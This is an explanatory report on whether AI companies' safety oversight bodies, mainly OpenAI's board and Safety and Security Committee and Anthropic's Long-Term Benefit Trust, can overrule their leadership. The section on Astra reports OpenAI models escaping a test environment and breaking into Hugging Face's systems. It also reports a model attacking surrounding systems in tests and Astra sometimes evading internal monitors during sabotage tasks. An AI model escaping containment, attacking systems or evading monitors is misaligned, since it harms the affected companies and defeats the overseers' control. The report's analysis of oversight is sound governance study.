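# Are frontier AI companies' internal safety oversight bodies independent enough to enforce their commitments?

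## What would make a safety body independent, and why did OpenAI's board lose to Sam Altman in 2023?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. All three have published safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, protect, delay or withhold models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies wrote these commitments themselves, and to a large extent they also judge whether they have kept them. They give that job to oversight bodies, which are the committees, officers, boards and trusts responsible for making sure a company keeps its commitments. Whether such a body could overrule the executives it oversees is more a question of corporate governance than of computer science. The one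 famous test case came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

Suppose a company finishes a model, a test suggests that the model would give real help to a weapon maker, and a rival is about to release something similar. Under its safety commitment, the company should wait. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that a pause would be so costly that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Often the people who run the tests also built the model. The company can break its commitment without anyone deciding to, if someone on a deadline reads an ambiguous result generously.

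### What legal power each kind of body has

An advisory group of employees has no legal power. Management can disband it, nobody can enforce its conclusions, and its members have little protection if they argue for something unwelcome. Its influence depends on good relations with the people it advises, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). An officer, such as a chief risk officer, has authority inside the company but is still an employee whom the chief executive can usually overrule or dismiss.

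A committee of the board of directors is in a stronger position because directors can replace the chief executive, but it has only as much of that power as the full board delegates to it. OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee is a board committee.

A trust or other outside entity gets its power from a contract or from a right to elect directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. Schuett and colleagues look most closely at Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays money into a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. The board's content rulings bind Meta. But if a company ignores a decision that a contract makes binding, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach, and the outside body cannot make anyone switch a model off.

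Most frontier companies have done little to make their safety bodies independent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of twelve companies, found that only three had board-level risk oversight and that chief executives had substantial discretion over most release decisions.

### Five tests of independence

The governance literature does not offer a single measure of independence, but the design choices that Schuett and co-authors examine reduce to five tests.

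1. Who appoints and removes the body's members? A company that picks every new member can steer the body over time. Schuett and colleagues favour letting the body choose its own later members, and they would bar anyone from removing a member over the substance of a decision.
2. What can it learn without management's leave? Executives may withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents.
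3. Can it stop a decision, or only comment on one?
4. Who can override or dissolve it? Google shut down its outside AI ethics council a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of the members.
5. Can outsiders see what it did? A body without legal force can still publish its view or resign in protest. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, did so publicly in 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

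The second test deserves more attention because non-executive directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. Banks and many listed companies deal with this through what auditors call the three lines model. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product and carry the basic responsibility for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who support and challenge those staff. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in operations and reports directly to the board. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far to trust the risk estimates they get from the chief risk officer.

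Schuett surveyed the public record and found that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Schuett does not present such a function as a complete solution, since senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. The same caution applies to all five tests, because they describe formal powers, which a body can hold but be unable to use.

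### The dismissal and the return

On paper, OpenAI's board in 2023 was about as powerful as an oversight body can be. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the business. OpenAI (2023) described the board as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Most of its members were independent directors, who held no shares in the company. Because a nonprofit has no owners, no shareholders could vote the directors out.

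OpenAI's board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On November 16, these four voted to remove Altman, and they announced the decision the next day. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered their ability to do their job, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

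After the board dismissed Altman, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of evidence that later emerged in court. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft also announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department (Good Morning America). The employees' threat was credible because they now had somewhere to go together. Toner later described in an interview an "intimidation tactic" aimed at getting her to restore Altman (Fortune, 2023). The board replaced Murati, the first interim chief, with Emmett Shear, but Altman returned four days after his dismissal.

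D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever also left the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined, giving Altman what Fortune (2023) called "a more favorable board". Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when three new directors also joined.

### What the directors had not been told

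For six months the public had little explanation beyond that one phrase about candour. In May 2024, Toner said in a podcast interview that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. A second Fortune report (2024) adds the complaints that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Toner and McCauley also wrote in The Economist that they stood by the dismissal, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

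Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, rejecting the two former directors' account and writing that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They added that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair point about how big the launch looked at the time, but it is consistent with the directors having found out from social media. Altman's openness with the new board is also weak evidence of how he dealt with the previous one.

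Their main support was an outside review. A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately given its reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of the company's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or commercial partners.

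That list does not include statements to the board, which were the main subject of Toner's complaint. Her account and the summary therefore conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Outsiders cannot compare the two much further because OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

### What came out under oath

More evidence about the events of 2023 emerged in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI who now has a rival AI company, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Witnesses testified about 2023 under oath, but no court has ruled that Altman deceived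 the board.

Much of the trial testimony supports Toner's version. Toner repeated under oath that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act, and that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley testified about Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever had been weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

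Murati gave the most specific evidence. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman's statement was true, she answered "No", according to Reuters reports that Lenz collected. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to New Yorker reporting relayed in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

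Murati was neither an outside director nor one of the people who voted, so her testimony makes it harder to attribute the whole affair to a personality clash between Altman and a few suspicious board members. But it concerns what Altman told a fellow executive, so it supports Toner's claim about inaccurate safety information without proving it. It is also in some tension with WilmerHale's finding on product safety. Even if the directors did not think any particular model was dangerous, they had reason to doubt what they heard about how models were checked for safety.

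### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The panel in Murati's testimony appears to be the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, and that they had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in other products. Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of the models the board had reviewed.

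In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The Newyorker, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that Microsoft had bypassed this body. They found that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing, without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. McCauley heard about the test informally. It was one of the warning signs behind Altman's dismissal, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

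In February 2023, after a Bing chatbot calling itself Sydney had alarmed users, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This account omitted GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, the only source for this sequence, Microsoft first denied the GPT-4 test and later confirmed it.

If the reports are right, people bypassed the joint board in both cases rather than overruling it. Microsoft ran its test without asking, and Altman told a colleague that no review was necessary. A review body that people can bypass needs a way to detect when they do, and OpenAI's directors had no independent way to do so.

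### How the 2023 board scores

| Test | Formal position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Strong: no shareholders could vote directors out | Three of the four who removed Altman lost their seats |
| Information | Weak: directors relied on executives | The documents behind the dismissal came from two executives, Murati and Sutskever |
| Power to stop a decision | Strong over the chief executive, unclear over individual releases | The board used its largest power; OpenAI published rules letting directors overrule management on safety only afterwards |
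| Override or dissolution | Nobody had a legal right to do either | Staff and Microsoft forced a reversal in four days |
| Visibility to outsiders | Weak | One vague reason at the time, an unpublished report, and most of the detail only at a trial in 2026 |

OpenAI's board had strong legal rights, but its very poor information undermined them. Directors who cannot check what the chief executive tells them will struggle to convince anyone else of their case.

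### Could a better board have won?

One reading of the episode is that no board can remove a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep. A company like OpenAI depends largely on employees who can leave and computing power that a partner supplies. The directors controlled the legal entity, but Microsoft was offering to hire the staff who accounted for much of its value. On this view, the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but nothing could have made the dismissal last.

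The other explanation is that these particular directors handled the firing badly. WilmerHale found that they did not expect their decision to destabilise the company. They had documents from two of the most senior people at OpenAI but showed none of them to staff. They chose an interim chief executive who was in touch with Altman about his possible return while privately supporting his removal. The directors had a reason for secrecy before the announcement, since advance notice would have given Altman time to organise, but that does not explain why they didn't share evidence afterwards.

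Murati's conduct is the best evidence for choosing between these readings, but it partly supports each. She had supplied part of the board's case herself and needed no explanation from it, yet she still backed Altman's return. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she did so because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. So knowing the facts was not enough to keep even an insider on the board's side. But the risk she feared came from hundreds of colleagues who did not know the facts, and some of them might have been willing to stay if the board had given them reasons.

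The second reading probably explains why the board lost so quickly and completely. With a documented case, a committed successor and a prepared explanation, the board would have had a real chance of winning, though perhaps not a good one while Microsoft's offer stood. But the first reading is still right that dismissing a popular founder risks the whole company on a single vote, as everyone involved knows. A power to delay one model's release would be much easier for staff to accept, because they wouldn't have to choose between their chief executive and their board.

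## Can OpenAI's safety bodies overrule its leadership now?

OpenAI's board can now check management without dismissing the chief executive, because its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a model's release on safety grounds. Below the SSC, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on each model's risks and advises management, but it cannot overrule anyone. The SSC can overrule management, at least with the rest of the board's support, but only if it learns of a problem in time.

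### How OpenAI decides to release a model

The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety commitment. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research as sources of such harm, and sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

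A release decision goes like this:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.
3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.
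4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person may reject the SAG's advice and accept the remaining risk.
5. The SSC can review the decision and require reports from management. "Where necessary", the board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

Management appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Management can also decide without the SAG, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group still has some influence because it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI must also document its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so colleagues could find a record if the chief executive ignored the SAG.

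The fifth step is weaker than it looks because the framework does not make the SSC's approval a condition of release, so management can release a model unless the directors intervene. The framework also does not require management to tell the SSC when it has rejected the SAG's advice. The SSC can demand any report, but it has to know that there is an issue to ask about, and in 2023 the directors were often unaware of such issues.

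Directors who want to reverse a decision also need a standard to hold management to. The framework's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as better organised than its predecessor but concludes that, because of this omission, it "isn't much of a commitment".

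A clause about competitors gives management more discretion. In the previous version, OpenAI said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Now it may lower the safeguards it requires if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but management decides whether OpenAI has met them.

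Management also controls the framework's rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes, and management then accepts or rejects its recommendation. The SSC therefore has a smaller role than seemed likely in 2024, when OpenAI said the committee would approve a new integrated safety framework.

OpenAI has added to the rules since April 2025 without replacing this procedure. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. For decisions about releases, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach. Management presents material changes to the newer document to the SSC "for oversight", which is not the same as asking for its consent. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but in September it was still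 using the 2025 thresholds.

### Where the SSC came from

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, the month Jan Leike resigned. Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI had promised that work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring, had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

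A committee that can delay releases might have helped with the GPT-4o schedule, but it would have done little about Leike's complaint, which was about how management divided up computing power long before there was a model to release.

At first the SSC was a weak check on management, because Altman and several senior employees belonged to it. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an "independent Board oversight committee" (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), and Altman left it. OpenAI declined to explain his departure. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so at least one member has been willing to defy a chief executive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety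 researcher, joined the committee in September 2026.

Accounts of the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) power differ. In 2024, OpenAI said the SSC had authority to delay a release "along with the full board". The 2025 framework lets the SSC review decisions but mentions only the board as able to reverse them. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News, describes the committee as having "the final say" on new models.

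The difference would matter if management refused a request. On the narrower reading, the dispute would go to the full board. Altman would have one vote among several, but the committee would have to persuade colleagues who had not studied the evidence as closely.

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC has ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. His refusal is weak evidence either way about the committee's power. A committee that management takes seriously might get what it wants in private without ever issuing an order, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from one that approved everything. OpenAI could publish the number of delays each year without revealing anything about its products.

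### What the attorneys general obtained

The SSC became more important in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a new corporate structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Critics, including Elon Musk, feared that the company would then put investors' returns ahead of the public benefit the nonprofit existed to serve. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and that October it settled terms with both attorneys general.

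The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. O'Brien reports that OpenAI also promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information its directors receive. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described the SSC's power in stronger terms than OpenAI's framework does. She said the committee can require extra safeguards, or halt a release, even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

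People who think nonprofit control is real can point to the nonprofit's right to appoint and remove directors, the strongest right a parent organisation can have over a company. They can also point out that OpenAI made these promises to two attorneys general, so abolishing the SSC would now break an agreement with them, whereas OpenAI could drop a promise in a blog post whenever it liked. Kolter told O'Brien that the terms largely confirm authority the committee already had. Even so, the committee's existence no longer depends only on OpenAI's goodwill.

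The Foundation's control may be nominal because, when the agreements took effect, almost all of its directors apart from Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. If that board approved a risky release, the Foundation could overrule it only if many of the same people changed their minds. Kolter does not have that conflict, but as an observer he has no vote on OpenAI Group's board. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". Calvin was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the SSC could hire its own staff.

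The Foundation's rights would still let a majority of directors stop a release if they became convinced it was dangerous. But the overlap is a serious weakness, because it makes them less likely to reach that view independently of the company's managers.

### Astra and the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The SSC's right to demand reports did not help, because management did not have the information either.

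Soon afterwards, OpenAI had a new and more capable model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. It also estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later.

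This is good evidence that OpenAI will accept delay and expense for safety, but it is less clear that the company followed its own rules. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, some Astra work continued under the new controls, and OpenAI released the model about two weeks after announcing that the framework needed to change. A generous reading is that OpenAI quickly worked out the necessary controls and allowed only compliant work to continue. A stricter reading is that it replaced the required halt with a partial pause and judged for itself that this was enough.

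The evidence on Astra was also mixed enough for a second opinion to be useful. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

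None of these four announcements mentions the SAG or the SSC. Both may well have been closely involved, but readers cannot tell whether they agreed with management, asked for the delay or accepted a schedule that management had already chosen. According to Ammon News, shortly after the release Kolter had still not commented publicly on the security incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his views.

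### The people who supply the evidence

The SSC depends on what others tell it, so changes among OpenAI's safety staff affect it directly. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The report described the move as streamlining ahead of a public share offering. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two accounts agree on the main fact, that responsibility now lies with separate senior people in existing teams.

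The new arrangement could work well, because specialists may judge a biological risk better than a general team would. But there may be nobody below the head of safety who sees how the risks combine. This makes Jain's position very important to the SSC, and Jain is part of management. However, OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with safety and security staff, which gives the directors some chance of hearing a different view.

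A dispute that autumn raised doubts about how freely staff can offer one. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, they wrote to the SSC, the SAG and a third body called the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, responds to several accusations. They deny leaking information to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outside groups beyond what their jobs required. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes.

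The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. It still matters for oversight. Korbak had been the technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Balesni says that he had been discussing industry-wide safety commitments with board members and senior executives, and that he believed he had their support. Contacts like these let directors learn things that management has not chosen to tell them. If other employees conclude that such conversations could get them fired, the SSC will hear less, whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals.

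The researchers' first request was that OpenAI keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. However, the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

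### A critic joins the committee

Christiano's appointment is the best sign that OpenAI wants the SSC to be able to question management. While working at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten the people who made it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

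Christiano brings the committee technical knowledge that most company directors lack, and he would be hard to mislead about a test result. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models before release. According to Ammon News, OpenAI said he would keep that role but recuse himself there from model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI. Recusal prevents him from helping the government judge a model whose release he also oversees. But the government loses his help with evaluations, and he may already know about rival companies' unreleased models. His government role doesn't make him less independent of OpenAI's management, but one expert member cannot replace a staff that works for the committee.

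### How the two bodies do on the five tests

| Test | SAG | SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Management appoints the members and the chair | The members are Foundation directors, and Altman is no longer one of them |
| Information | Gets detailed reports, written by staff who answer to management | Can demand any report, but relies mainly on management's briefings |
| Power to stop a decision | None | Can delay a release, though accounts differ on whether it needs the full board |
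| Override or dissolution | Management can reject its advice or decide without it | The full board might overrule it, but abolishing it would breach OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general |
| Visibility to outsiders | Employees can request summaries, but the public sees only what OpenAI publishes | Kolter will not say whether it has ever delayed a release |

A decision by the SSC is more likely to last than the 2023 board's was, because delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing Altman. But the SSC's access to information has improved much less. Giving it a small staff of its own, with the right to see test results at the same time as the SAG, would probably make it more independent than any further legal power would.

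## Can Anthropic's trust and Responsible Scaling Officer constrain its leadership?

Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company it controls. Anthropic instead lets outsiders choose most of its directors, through the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. An Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The trust can change who runs Anthropic, but only slowly, and the founders can overrule it if employees side with them. The RSO is involved closely enough in releases to stop one, but Anthropic gave the post first to one co-founder and then to another.

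### Who votes on what

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Like OpenAI Group, it is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
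| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders can fill three board seats without anyone else's support. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. That share lapses once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling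 the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a filing seen by Reuters and reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The arrangement also makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from some of its usual rules on independent directors.

Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but they cannot use those shares to vote out a director who delays a product. They have other sources of influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner stresses that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured the company. But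 Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 helped reverse Altman's dismissal, even though Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board.

### What the trustees can do

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, in consultation with the company and after notifying a committee of its board (Anthropic, 2026). This is close to the self-selecting body that governance researchers recommend, although management can comment on candidates.

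Anthropic's registration statement explicitly says that trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. One of their four board seats carries an extra approval requirement, according to Zinner. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, which is less than a majority.

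In 2023 Anthropic said that large supermajorities of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, which it called a failsafe for an experimental design. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that since the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Needing employee support does restrain the founders, since many people join Anthropic because they care about safety. But employees also tend to own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 they sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive. The founders can use the override most easily when one of them is popular and in a dispute with outsiders, which is when the trust would most need protection from it.

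### If the trustees opposed a release

Suppose Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to release a model and the trustees think its safeguards are too weak.

To constrain a decision by Anthropic's leadership, the trust would first have to know about it. Before the listing, the company's charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions. One example is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). An ordinary product launch does not clearly qualify. The 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy also required management to share its decision on a model, and the evidence behind it, with the board and the trust before going ahead.

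The trustees could then object, and Amodei could ignore them. Their next step would be to persuade the directors they had elected. The trustees cannot simply instruct these directors, who owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement. The board supervises management and can order a delay, but all four directors elected by the trustees would probably have to agree. Amodei holds one of the other three seats, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the board's chair, holds another. Who gets the third depends on the founders' share.

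If one of the four sided with Amodei, the trustees could remove that director and elect another. This threat is serious in a long dispute, but in a short one Anthropic might release the model before the new director's first meeting. The founders could meanwhile ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

In early October 2026 the trustees would have been in a much weaker position. One of their board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three trust-elected directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as loops notes. Amodei could therefore have won a board vote on the release even if all three trust-elected directors had opposed him.

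### Which doubts the filings settled

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had disclosed that shareholders could override the trustees, but not how large a majority they would need. If the threshold was low enough, or a few big investors held enough shares, the trust's right to elect directors might give it little power.

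The filings show that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, which gave the trust one of five seats at first and three eventually. The filings also show that Amazon and Google, the investors that critics worried about most, hold shares without general voting rights. Before the listing, the charter itself gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert its special share into ordinary stock only with the trustees' consent.

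However, there is still reason to worry about who can overrule the trustees. In 2024, the fear was that outside investors would disable the trust to protect their returns. Now the people best placed to disable it are the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, and the employees who work for them.

In October, shortly before the listing, loops pointed out that Anthropic had published neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict the trustees' choice of directors. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from The Wall Street Journal, still called the trust opaque.

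### The case for the trust

The lawyers who helped design the trust wanted to fix a weakness in the public benefit corporation. Shareholders usually elect its directors, so they can replace a director who takes the duty to the public seriously. Anthropic's solution was to have people with no financial interest in the company elect most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the aim was to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit in decisions with consequences far beyond the company.

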